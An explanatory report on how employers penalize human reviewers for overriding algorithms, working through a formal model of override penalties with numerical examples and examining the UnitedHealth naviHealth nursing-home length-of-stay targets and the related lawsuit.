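# When organizations penalize human reviewers for overriding the algorithm

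## How employers make it costly to disagree with an algorithm

Insurers, hospitals, government offices and online platforms use algorithms to score people, rank cases and recommend decisions. Many of these organizations keep a human reviewer who reads the recommendation and makes the final decision. A reviewer who decides differently from the algorithm has overridden it. Reviewers usually have the formal right to do this, but how often they do it depends in part on the negative consequences they face, many of which their employer controls.

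A supervisor at the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, described a common situation. The county's software has given a family a high-risk score, but the allegation is mild and nobody sees a safety concern. The call screener asks whether they still have to send the case for investigation. Not sending it means going through an override procedure and writing out the reasons, and staff have heard that an analytics team meets every month to discuss how often they override. The supervisor talks it through with the screener because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed 13 of the hotline's workers for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), and some said they sometimes go along with the score against their own judgment.

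An override penalty is any burden that a reviewer bears for disagreeing with the algorithm but not for agreeing with it, such as a reprimand or twenty minutes of extra typing. Adherence is the share of cases in which the final decision matches the recommendation. If reviewers override 4 cases in 100, adherence is 96%.

Employers have reasons to want that figure high, and some are good. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of what workers need from AI in different workplace roles, quotes a manager as saying that when staff ignore the system's output, "it breaks everything for everyone else". That complaint is fair where one person's schedule depends on another's. An agency may also want its officers to treat similar cases alike, or may have bought the tool because it predicted better than the staff did.

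### What the reviewer is there to add

Lawmakers and agencies rely heavily on human reviewers, expecting them to catch the algorithm's mistakes and to look at the individual case, which a fixed rule cannot do. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for human review.

Much of a reviewer's value comes from information the algorithm lacks. In one Allegheny case, the score seemed high mainly because the records included the child's father, but the call screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller had described a worrying relative who was visiting, which the software could not take into account. Screeners also noticed when separated parents repeatedly reported each other, which raises the score whether or not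 the child is in danger. This report calls such facts "the reviewer's own information."

Even a reviewer with no private information can catch errors, such as a record attached to the wrong person or a score that makes no sense for the case. Green doubts that people do this well. Most of the research he reviews finds that people are poor at telling good algorithmic advice from bad, and he concludes that they typically override algorithms in harmful ways.

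Having a human reviewer also means that a family can find out who made a decision and hold that person accountable. Green worries that agencies and vendors use this arrangement to shift responsibility for a faulty tool onto its operators. An override penalty makes that worse, because the reviewer is then blamed for decisions she could not change without risking a penalty. The stricter policies in Green's survey call for reviewers with the competence and authority to override. An employer can fully meet that requirement and still penalize reviewers for using their authority.

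### Five forms of pressure

The example that opens each of the following descriptions is invented.

An adherence target is a management goal for how closely decisions must match an algorithm's output. A lender might ask its underwriters to match the credit model in 95% of files and include the figure in their annual reviews. An underwriter with 200 files a month can then override the model ten times. Suppose she has used nine overrides by the twentieth, and the model looks wrong on the current file but might also be wrong on the next. Her decision now depends on how many overrides she has left, which has nothing to do with the applicant. Even an unwritten target can put pressure on reviewers. The Allegheny workers did not know whether the analytics team had an acceptable override rate in mind, but they still felt that in some months they had overridden too often.

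A time quota sets the number of cases a reviewer must complete or the time allowed for each, which limits how far he can look into them. It applies to every file alike, but it penalizes overrides when disagreeing takes longer than agreeing. For example, a claims reviewer must close 60 files in an eight-hour day. If agreeing with the algorithm takes him six minutes per file, 60 agreements fill six hours and leave two hours spare. If overriding takes thirty minutes, because he has to phone the clinic and draft a letter, each override uses 24 minutes of that spare time, and the sixth override of the day puts him behind. The quota can also prevent overrides, since a reviewer with six minutes may never find the fact that would have made him disagree.

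The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure alone makes people rely more on automated advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation in pathology, cites experiments in which it increased reliance and others in which it reduced it. The claims reviewer's arithmetic does not depend on this effect.

One-sided justification is a rule that requires reviewers to explain their overrides or get approval for them, but requires neither when they agree with the algorithm. In a benefits office, for example, a reviewer can accept a fraud score and close the file with one click, but must write at least a hundred words to override it.

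A trial with American doctors showed that requiring a written reason for going against a recommendation can change behaviour, in this case for the better. When a doctor ordered an antibiotic for a respiratory infection that did not call for one, an alert asked for a written justification. According to the trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, doctors could cancel the order without giving a reason. If they kept the order and left the box empty, a note that no justification was given appeared in the patient's record, where other doctors could read it. A systematic review, *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, reports that the alert reduced inappropriate prescribing by 7 percentage points relative to the comparison group. An earlier, smaller pilot had found no significant effect.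 The alert applied a general guideline and did not make a prediction about the individual patient, so the trial is direct evidence about the rule but only indirect evidence about algorithms. The alert would presumably also discourage a doctor who had a good reason to prescribe but needed time to write it down.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested something similar with no employer involved. In the study, 2,784 online workers checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. This small extra task reduced both necessary and unnecessary corrections, so more errors got through. Overall accuracy did not suffer. It was 68% with the extra task and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared in the fuller statistical analysis. An employer that wants reviewers to think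 carefully without discouraging overrides can ask for a reason whether they agree or disagree with the algorithm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this, along with audits of a sample of agreements.

When employers require approval for overrides, reviewers can agree with the algorithm on their own but need a superior's consent to disagree. Suppose a customs officer wants to release a container that a risk model has flagged. She can hold it without a signature, but she needs the shift manager's signature to release it, and the shift manager is in a meeting until four. Until then the container stays put, because "hold" is the default, the decision that the system records unless the reviewer changes it. Besides losing the afternoon, the officer has the awkward task of telling her boss that she knows better than a system the boss may have chosen.

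Under one-sided blame, a reviewer is blamed for a bad result after overriding the algorithm but not for an equally bad result after agreeing with it. For example, if two parole officers each release a man who then commits a robbery, the officer who followed a low risk score hears her chief blame the tool, while the officer who overrode a high score faces an inquiry. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, formally model this kind of penalty and point out that it is greater for overriding a cautious recommendation than a lenient one, because the harm from an overcautious decision often stays invisible, as when an employer never learns how a rejected job applicant would have performed.

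In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge a doctor whose cancer patient came to harm after the doctor had either followed or rejected the hospital AI's advice on the chemotherapy dose. American adults, asked to imagine themselves as jurors, rated the doctor's reasonableness at 5.45 out of 7 for following advice to give the standard dose and 4.74 for rejecting it. German doctors gave similar ratings of 6.03 and 5.31. Part of the gap comes from the dose, because a doctor who rejects standard advice ends up giving an unusual treatment. But when the doctor gave the same unusual dose with the same result, the Americans still gave a higher rating if the AI had recommended it (5.16) than if it had not (4.74). The study measured judgments about an imaginary lawsuit, not discipline at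 work, but a hospital that worries about juries has a motive to discourage its staff from overriding the AI.

### Misplaced trust and compliance under pressure

Reviewers also accept wrong recommendations because they believe them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, occurs even without pressure from an employer. It leads people to fail to act because the system raised no alert, or to follow bad advice despite contrary evidence.

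An algorithm's wrong suggestions can greatly reduce reviewers' accuracy, even when the reviewers have no adherence target to meet. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up the radiologists' confidence. Of the next forty, twelve were wrong. On those twelve, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

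It is unclear how far such numbers apply to ordinary work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found none used experts on tasks that fitted their own jobs, and the studies that found bias under the same conditions found a much weaker effect. Several of the others used online workers who had no stake in the answer and an incentive to hurry. Some of what researchers have measured as trust may therefore reflect only that participants had no reason to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

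The Allegheny supervisor faces pressure to agree, which is a different problem from automation bias. Kawakami and colleagues found that in many cases workers there agreed with the score because they felt that the organization wanted them to, not because they trusted the score. A reviewer with automation bias would give the algorithm's answer even in private, with nothing to lose, whereas a reviewer under pressure would give her own.

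Pressure can also make people use a tool less. In an experiment reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI when they thought a human resources manager would hold that reliance against them. This belief, rather than any difference in the tool's quality, caused the drop. The workers were right about evaluators, since participants who took the manager's role gave reliance on AI a negative weight about 36% as large as the positive weight they gave accuracy.

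To address misplaced trust, an employer can train reviewers on cases where the recommendation is known to be wrong, or have them commit to a judgment before they see the recommendation. Explaining the recommendation is the more popular remedy, but the evidence for it is poor. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) starts from the finding that explanations do not appear to reduce over-reliance, and tests designs that force people to think first. A 2026 review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, adds that explanations can occasionally raise trust in wrong advice.

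A good explanation of the score doesn't help a supervisor who already thinks the score is wrong. It might even confirm her view, but she would still have to fill out the form to override the score. Her employer has to remove the penalty for disagreeing or impose the same one for agreeing. Employers could also pay for accuracy, though results so far are mixed. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports an experiment with 180 people in which a "dynamic" incentive scheme reduced over-reliance and improved results, while a static scheme led people to game it. In the emissions experiment, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no real difference.

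Over the years, the two conditions can also become hard to tell apart, even for the reviewer herself. The hotline workers believed they disagreed with the score less than they once had, partly because they had grown used to the tool and partly because they had given up on anyone acting on their feedback.

### What counts as evidence of a penalty

Documents are the strongest proof that a rule exists. A manual may set a target, or a screen may have a text box under only one of its two buttons. Such documents do not prove that anyone decided a case differently because of the rule. Testimony can provide evidence of this, but it comes only from people who agreed to talk, and workers may sense a target that management never set. The Allegheny interviews show that some staff felt watched and sometimes gave in, but not whether the county had a target number. Complaints in lawsuits require even more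 caution because they present one side's allegations, which the company usually denies.

An investigator can fill the gap by measuring behaviour, for example by comparing override rates before and after a target comes in. An employer can also test reviewers with seeded errors, which are cases where the algorithm's recommendation is known to be wrong. A reviewer who accepts the wrong recommendation may have been fooled by it or afraid to override it. Running the same cases without the penalty would largely settle which.

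The override rate alone doesn't show how well reviewers catch the algorithm's errors. Two offices could each handle 1,000 cases and override the algorithm in 30 of them, so that both report an adherence of 97%. In one, the algorithm might have been wrong 30 times and the reviewers caught every error. In the other, it might have been wrong 150 times, and the reviewers caught 30 errors and approved the other 120. A higher override rate would not be reassuring either, because Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it in bail decisions. To judge an office, an evaluator needs to know how often its reviewers override wrong recommendations and how often they override right ones. That requires establishing the right answer for each case, which can take months in bail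 or child welfare and may never be possible for a defendant who stayed in jail.

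## What a penalty for disagreeing does to decisions

In a mathematical model, unlike in bail or child welfare, the right answer to every case is known. McLaughlin and Spiess's model assumes a competent reviewer who understands the algorithm and wants what her employer wants. But she faces a larger penalty for a mistake if she made it against the algorithm's recommendation. In the model, that extra penalty alone makes the organization's decisions worse.

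### The model

The reviewer has to choose between a safe action and a risky one. For a judge setting bail, jail is safe and release is risky. Release is right for defendants who would return to court and stay out of trouble, and the rest are the bad cases. The judge can make two mistakes. Jailing someone needlessly has cost c₁, and releasing someone who then commits a crime has cost c₂.

The judge and the algorithm each have information that the other lacks. She has heard the defendant answer questions in court, and the algorithm draws on records of thousands of past defendants. It gives her a recommendation of "safe" or "risky" and nothing else. She combines this with her own information, arrives at a probability p that the case is bad, and picks the action with the lower expected cost. Release costs p × c₂ on average and jail costs (1 − p) × c₁, so she releases the defendant when

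p ≤ c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

If a release that goes wrong is three times as costly as a needless detention, she releases anyone whose risk is 25% or less.

The penalty, delta (Δ), is an extra loss that she, but not the organization, bears when she overrides the recommendation and turns out to be wrong. When the algorithm recommends jail, her loss from a release that goes wrong rises to c₂ + Δ, and her cutoff drops to c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ). When it recommends release, her loss from needless detention rises to c₁ + Δ, and her cutoff rises to (c₁ + Δ) / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ).

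With costs of 1 and 3 and a delta of 4, the cutoff is 12.5% after a recommendation to jail and 62.5% after a recommendation to release. Suppose the judge puts a defendant's risk at 20% after considering everything, including the recommendation. Without the penalty, she would release him. With it, she jails him if the algorithm recommended jail, even though she still thinks the risk is 20%. The penalty would also lead her to release a defendant whose risk she puts at 50% if the algorithm recommended release.

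McLaughlin and Spiess prove two results that hold however the good and bad cases are distributed. Proposition 1 is that a larger delta never reduces adherence. As delta grows without limit, the reviewer overrides the recommendation only when she is certain the override is right. Proposition 2 is that the organization's expected losses never fall as delta grows, because the penalty keeps the reviewer from acting on what she knows. In some settings, the losses become so large that the organization would do better to give her no recommendation.

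That last outcome can arise when the algorithm alone would make more mistakes than the reviewer alone and the penalty is large enough. Suppose good and bad cases are equally common, either kind of mistake carries a loss of 1, the reviewer's own reading is right in 90 cases out of 100 and the algorithm's in 70, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 34 cases, of which she is right in 27 and the algorithm in 7. Without a penalty, she overrides in all 34 and makes 10 mistakes, those 7 plus 3 where both were wrong, the same number as she would make alone. If delta is 3, each wrong override carries a loss of 4 for her. Overriding in the 34 disputed cases would then give her a total loss of 7 × 4 = 28, while giving in would give her a loss of 27. She therefore gives in every time, and the office makes 30 mistakes instead of 10.

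### A worked example

In McLaughlin and Spiess's main example, the reviewer and the algorithm are equally well informed. The reviewer's information is a number H and the algorithm's is a number M. The two numbers are unrelated, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A case is bad if H + M is at least 1. The algorithm recommends the safe action when M is above 1/2. The paper gives the cutoffs for this example but no percentages, and it applies delta only to overrides of a safe recommendation. The percentages below use its formulas with the same delta for overrides in both directions and a loss of 1 for either type of mistake.

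On her own, the reviewer takes the safe action when H is above 1/2. The cases can be plotted in a square with H along the bottom and M up the side. A diagonal from the top left corner to the bottom right separates good cases from bad, and her cutoff is a vertical line through the middle. Her mistakes fall in the two triangles between that line and the diagonal. Each triangle has two sides of length 1/2 and an area of 1/8, so together they contain 25% of all cases. The algorithm alone also errs in 25% of cases, since its cutoff is the horizontal line through the middle.

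Now the reviewer sees the recommendation. If it is "safe", M lies somewhere between 1/2 and 1, and for any H below 1/2 the chance that the case is bad is 2H. Overriding therefore has an expected cost to her of 2H × (1 + Δ), and agreeing has an expected cost of 1 − 2H. She overrides when H is no greater than

t = 1 / (2 × (2 + Δ)).

By symmetry, she overrides a "risky" recommendation when H is above 1 − t. Each recommendation comes up half the time, so she overrides in a share t of all cases. Her wrong overrides fill two small triangles with sides of length t, or t² in total, and the other t − t² correct a mistake by the algorithm. The algorithm is wrong in 1/4 of cases, so 1/4 − t + t² of its mistakes survive. Adding her own wrong overrides gives a total error rate of

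1/4 − t + 2t².

The error rate is 1/4 − t + 2t². With no penalty, t is 1/4 and the error rate is 12.5%, half what the reviewer or the algorithm would have alone. A delta of 2 lowers t to 1/8 and raises the error rate to 15.6%. A delta of 8 lowers t to 1/20 and raises the error rate to 20.5%. With an unlimited delta, t is zero and the error rate is back at 25%. The table shows the same results for an office with 1,600 cases.

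| Delta | Overrides | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Algorithm's mistakes accepted | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 (25%) | 300 | 100 | 100 | 200 (12.5%) |
| 2 | 200 (12.5%) | 175 | 25 | 225 | 250 (15.6%) |
| 8 | 80 (5%) | 76 | 4 | 324 | 328 (20.5%) |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 400 (25%) |

In the bottom row the organization is paying for a reviewer and getting the algorithm's results.

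Abolishing every formal penalty may not reduce delta to zero. McLaughlin and Spiess show that a reviewer who treats the recommendation as her starting point behaves the same way if she is loss-averse, meaning that she minds a loss more than she enjoys an equal gain. Someone who feels losses twice as strongly as gains would act as if delta were 1. In the example, that would raise errors from 12.5% to 13.9%.

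### What a manager would see

Errors rise from 200 to 328 as the penalty grows, but the manager of this office probably can't see those totals, which are in the right-hand column of the table. He can follow up the overrides and find that 75% were justified with no penalty, 87.5% with a delta of 2, and 95% with a delta of 8. It looks as though the staff have learned to override only when they have good reason to, and in a sense they have.

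The penalty produces this pattern because reviewers first give up the overrides they are least sure of. Between the first and second rows of the table, 200 overrides disappear. Of these, 75 were wrong, and the office is better off without them, but 125 were right. More generally, whenever both kinds of mistake carry a loss of 1 and the reviewer judges the odds correctly, any override she still makes has at most a 1 in (2 + Δ) chance of being wrong, or 1 in 10 when Δ is 8. A high success rate among overrides may therefore show only that the penalty keeps reviewers from disagreeing unless they are nearly certain.

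The manager would learn more from the cases where the reviewer agreed. With no penalty, 100 of the 1,200 accepted recommendations are wrong, or 8.3%. A penalty (delta) of 2 raises this to 16.1%, and a penalty of 8 raises it to 21.3%. He can estimate this error rate by auditing a random sample of agreements or by planting known errors, but an office that follows up only its overrides will never detect it.

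### Paperwork and time quotas

Delta represents blame, which comes only after a bad result. A form or a required approval burdens the reviewer on every override, even when she is right. McLaughlin and Spiess give the cutoffs for this kind of fixed burden but do not work through an example. The calculations in the rest of this part extend their analysis and do not appear in their paper.

If the fixed cost is d times the cost of a mistake, the reviewer overrides a safe recommendation when 2H + d is no more than 1 − 2H, which means when H is at most (1 − d)/4. If d is 0.5, she overrides in 12.5% of cases and the office makes errors in 15.6%, the same as with a delta of 2. A form that bothers her half as much as a mistake is therefore as damaging as a reprimand that bothers her twice as much as a mistake. If d reaches 1, she never overrides, even when she is certain that the algorithm is wrong,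 whereas with a delta of any size she would still override when certain.

The model assumes that the reviewer cares about each mistake as much as the organization does. A reviewer who will never meet the applicant, and who faces twenty minutes of typing if she disagrees with the algorithm, may care less. Though it might seem unlikely, filling in the form could then matter half as much to her as jailing the wrong person.

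A time quota can do harm even without a penalty for overriding. Suppose the reviewer has no time to open the file, so she never learns H and has only the recommendation, which is right 75% of the time. Her best course is always to follow it, which gives an error rate of 25%, or 400 errors in 1,600 cases. If the quota leaves her time for half the files, chosen at random, she overrides 200 recommendations, 150 rightly and 50 wrongly, and the office makes 300 errors.

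A delta of 2 also produced 200 overrides, but only 250 errors. The quota causes more errors because it removes good and bad overrides alike, whereas the penalty removes the doubtful ones first.

Penalties can also discourage reviewers from opening the file at all. With no penalty, opening a file reduces the reviewer's expected loss by 0.125 of a mistake. That reduction falls to 0.0625 with a delta of 2, and to 0.025 with a delta of 8, because she would rarely act on what she finds. If the effort of reading the file is as bad for her as 0.05 of a mistake, she still reads it at a delta of 2 but stops at a delta of 8. The error rate then rises to 25%, instead of the 20.5% in the table.

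### Withholding some recommendations

The obvious remedy is to remove the penalty. McLaughlin and Spiess consider two changes the algorithm's designer can make if it stays. The algorithm can be more sparing with the recommendation that reviewers are afraid to override. If judges dare not release anyone against a recommendation to jail, for example, it should recommend jail in fewer cases. The algorithm can also make no recommendation when its own information is inconclusive.

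In the worked example, the algorithm could recommend the risky action when M is below 1/3, the safe one when M is above 2/3, and neither in between. When the reviewer gets no recommendation, she learns that M is between 1/3 and 2/3, and she can use her own information freely because there is nothing to override. With a delta of 2 in both directions, errors in each outer third make up 5/144 of all cases and errors in the middle third make up 1/36. The total error rate is 9.7%, compared with 15.6% when the algorithm always makes a recommendation. At a delta of 8, the error rate is 11.9% instead of 20.5%. Removing the penalty as well would lower it to 8.3%.

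McLaughlin and Spiess also prove that an algorithm with this third option can always do at least as well as both the reviewer alone and the algorithm alone. The proof requires that deciding without a recommendation carries no penalty, a condition an employer could easily break. If the case system records "deny" whenever the algorithm makes no recommendation, and reviewers must fill out a form to change it, the default acts as a recommendation.

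Some reviewers see a full risk score instead of a one-word recommendation, and they may treat a high score as an instruction. In that case, the designer can hide borderline scores. Losing this information could only hurt the decisions of a reviewer who faced no penalty, but a reviewer who is penalized for disagreeing can gain more from the freedom to use her own judgment than she loses by not seeing the score.

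Experiments support selective advice but have not yet shown that it remedies the effects of penalties. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024), 1,083 people decided whether to hire 25 imaginary applicants, with no penalty for overriding the algorithm. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had the applicant's personality type. Participants made the right choice 69.5% of the time without advice, 76.2% with an algorithm that always recommended its best guess, and 78.8% with one that gave no recommendation for two of the five personality types. The best result, 81.6%, came from an algorithm that always gave a recommendation but was tuned to the sales and communications jobs, where participants were unsure. The tuning ignored the engineering jobs, where every applicant was good and participants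 knew it. People overrode this algorithm more often than the one that gave its best guess (25.6% of the time against 19.7%) and still made the right choice more often.

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, found that giving people less information can also help by keeping them from misreading an AI's score. They asked 150 loan specialists to approve or deny applications. Those who saw only whether the score was above 50% were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the exact score. The specialists faced no penalty for disagreeing with the AI and had no useful information that it lacked.

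### How well the model fits real reviewers

The model's central claim is that a recommendation can change a decision without changing what the decision-maker believes. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) tests this claim in Kentucky, where judges set bail over the phone and court officers could already tell them whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation not to require money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The method of calculating risk stayed the same, so the recommendation gave judges no new information about a defendant whose risk level they had already heard.

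Nevertheless, the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the line between moderate and high risk. This estimate accounts for judges having used the risk levels in only about 80% of cases before the law. Paperwork is an unlikely explanation, since a judge could override the recommendation just by giving the officer a reason such as "flight risk". Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because they could point to the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime. Reducing the penalty for mistakes made in agreement with advice shifts the cutoff in the same direction as delta, the added penalty for mistakes made against advice. But court records do not show what judges were afraid of, and some may have accepted the legislature's view of who should go free. The study also does not establish that the decisions became worse, which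 is what Proposition 2 would predict of a penalty.

Tennis officials also adjust their decisions to avoid the mistakes with the worst consequences for them. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a line call and have the Hawk-Eye camera system check it. Reversing a wrong "out" call can be awkward, because the call has stopped play and the umpire has to decide whether to replay the point. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) found that officials under review called more close balls in. Within 20 millimetres of the line, mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points and mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1. The study supports the idea of a shifting cutoff, although tournaments did not adopt the system at random. It provides little evidence about overrides, because the officials saw no recommendation before they made a call.

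The emissions-checking experiment by Beck and colleagues comes closest to testing a fixed penalty per override. The model predicts that such a penalty will reduce both corrections and overall accuracy. The extra typing in the experiment reduced corrections but not overall accuracy, probably because the corrections people gave up were no better than guesses. In the model, the reviewer interprets her own information and the recommendation correctly, so even her most doubtful override is worth making. When reviewers judge badly, discouraging overrides may not reduce accuracy and may even improve it.

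The model also assumes that delta is never negative. Workers who expect to be marked down for relying on AI may override too much.

Finally, the model assumes that the reviewer shares her employer's view of how bad each mistake is. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that if she does not, pressure to follow the algorithm may improve decisions. The judge in the earlier example, with costs of 1 and 3, should release anyone whose risk is 25% or less. If she fears a bad headline and privately treats a release that goes wrong as nine times as bad as a needless detention, she will release only people whose risk is 10% or less. A delta of 2 for wrongly overriding a recommendation to release would raise her cutoff in those cases to (1 + 2) / (1 + 9 + 2), which is the 25% her employer wanted. The same delta for wrongly overriding a recommendation to jail would make her even more cautious.

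## UnitedHealth's naviHealth: keeping nursing home stays close to a prediction

naviHealth manages nursing home stays for American health insurers. Its software predicts how long each patient will stay, and the health news outlet STAT reported in November 2023 that managers expected staff to keep actual stays within 1% of the prediction. The insurer UnitedHealth, which owns naviHealth, faces a lawsuit over the software. The company denies that the software makes coverage decisions or that staff are punished for departing from its predictions, and no court has yet decided who is right.

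### From a prediction to a denial

The patients have Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people and some disabled people. After leaving hospital, some need weeks of nursing or physical therapy in a nursing home. naviHealth began managing these stays for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it in May 2020.

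The software, nH Predict, compares a patient with similar past patients. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the software's estimates include the length of the stay, how much physical function the patient may regain, how much therapy that will take and how much help the patient will need afterwards. Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice president of clinical operations, states under oath that staff use these estimates to prepare for discharge, for example by arranging home care or ordering safety devices.

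About 1,500 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, follow patients already in nursing homes. They use nH Predict's estimates to help choose when to review whether a patient still qualifies for coverage. For each review, the coordinator collects the patient's records from the nursing home, then either approves more days or refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors. These are doctors who, unlike coordinators, can deny coverage. They have to apply Medicare's criteria, which include whether the patient needs daily skilled care that, as a practical matter, only a nursing home can provide.

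On paper this procedure favours the patient, because a coordinator can approve days on her own but needs a doctor to deny them. A target for keeping stays close to the prediction would instead give her a reason not to approve days beyond the predicted discharge date. If that date is treated as the recommendation, each such approval is an override, and it would count against her target. To meet the target, she could schedule an earlier review, refer to a doctor a doubtful case that she would otherwise have approved, or urge the family to plan for the predicted date.

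Even an accurate prediction is a poor guide to whether a particular patient still qualifies for coverage. If similar patients stayed 16.6 days on average, many of them stayed longer, presumably because they needed to.

naviHealth also used the software before stays began. According to Druga, staff who reviewed requests for admission used to run an nH Predict report when they referred a request to a medical director. naviHealth ended the practice in May 2023. UnitedHealth maintains that the directors never relied on nH Predict to deny such a request.

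### The 3% and 1% targets

In *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (2023), Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT described internal documents that set the 1% target for 2023, down from 3% in 2022. Former employees told the reporters that staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days.

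One of those employees, Amber Lynch, was an occupational therapist and former naviHealth case manager. She said the company fired her for missing the length-of-stay target and for falling behind on her caseload's documentation. Her account is evidence that missing the target counted against her, but not that it alone would have gotten her fired. Lynch also said that the algorithm left out much that affects recovery, such as a patient's other illnesses or pneumonia caught during the stay. A coordinator in touch with the nursing home would know about the pneumonia and could take it into account when reviewing the algorithm's prediction.

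The reporting doesn't make clear whether the target applied to each patient's stay or to an average over many patients. If it applied to each stay, and nH Predict estimated 16.6 days for one patient, a 3% margin would be half a day either way, so the stay would have to last between 16.1 and 17.1 days. Insurers cover nursing home care by the day, so only a 17-day stay would fit. A 1% margin would be about four hours either way, and nobody could meet the target for this patient because no whole number of days falls in that range.

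The target therefore makes sense only as an average. The former employees said it covered the patients they oversaw, which suggests an average for each employee, although their descriptions don't rule out a team or company figure as well. The table shows what each reading allows, using an invented caseload of 20 patients with the same prediction.

| Margin | One patient, predicted to stay 16.6 days | Twenty patients, predicted to stay 332 days in total |
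|---|---|---|
| 3% | 17 days | 323 to 341 days |
| 1% | No whole number of days | 329 to 335 days |

An average leaves room for a long stay if other stays are short. Suppose one of the 20 patients catches pneumonia and needs 27 days. With a 3% margin, the other 19 can stay a total of 314 days, which is 1.4 days less than their combined prediction. With a 1% margin, they can stay only 308 days, or 7.4 days less. If enough of them recover early, no one loses days they need. Otherwise the coordinator has to cut days from patients who still need them or miss her target.

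A coordinator who ignored the target and decided every case correctly would usually miss it by chance. If the predictions are right on average, but individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of six days, her average for 20 patients would fall within 1% of the prediction about one time in ten, and within 3% about three times in ten. Even with 200 patients, she would be within 1% only about 30% of the time. She would need about 5,000 patients for her average to fall within 1% of the prediction 95% of the time.

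The six days are an assumption. A target that counted only stays that ran too long would be easier to meet, but with 20 patients she would still miss it almost half the time. A company with many thousands of patients could reasonably use a 1% margin to check whether its predictions are right on average, but one employee could meet it reliably only by steering stays towards the prediction.

### What the company denies

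UnitedHealth calls nH Predict a guide that helps staff and families plan care. It says that only medical directors deny coverage, and that they do so by applying Medicare's criteria to each patient. The plaintiffs allege that naviHealth does not let employees deviate from nH Predict and disciplines or fires those who do. UnitedHealth Group denies that allegation in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September.

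The company denied a whole paragraph of the complaint in a single sentence, without saying whether naviHealth had a length-of-stay target, how managers used it or what happened to people who missed it. It has been more specific about its doctors, agreeing to produce documents showing that medical directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or denied. That would rule out one obvious incentive for the doctors, but the target STAT described applied to the staff who decide which cases the doctors see.

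### How staff records became evidence

The lawsuit is named after Gene Lokken, who was admitted to a Wisconsin hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. His estate alleges that UnitedHealth stopped covering his nursing home care after about 19 days. His estate and another patient's estate filed *Plaintiffs’ Class Action Complaint* (2023) on 14 November 2023, and the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) added more patients and families as plaintiffs.

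In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and for breach of the implied duty of good faith. Both depend on the members' plan documents, in which the insurer stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. The court can therefore consider whether UnitedHealth kept that promise without deciding how much care each patient should have had.

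The coordinators' targets matter because the case now depends on who really made the decisions. In their *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), the patients and families asked for records of how naviHealth evaluates, pays and disciplines its employees. They argued that coordinators are the main users of nH Predict, and that naviHealth evaluates them directly on how closely they follow its outputs. UnitedHealth Group replied that coordinators' performance measures could not show that doctors relied on nH Predict, since coordinators cannot deny coverage.

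That reply is correct about who signs a denial, but a coordinator also affects the outcome by choosing which cases to refer. Suppose coordinators review 1,000 cases, approve 700 and refer 300, and the medical directors deny 270 of those. Then a target makes the coordinators refer another 100 patients they would otherwise have approved. If the directors deny these at the same rate, 90 more patients lose coverage, even though a doctor has signed every denial. If the directors review the 100 cases from scratch and approve them all, the target wastes the doctors' time but no patient loses coverage. To tell which happened, the court would need to know what pressure the coordinators were under and how often directors disagreed with them. It would also help to know how long the directors had for each case, which is the central issue in the dispute over Cigna's reviews.

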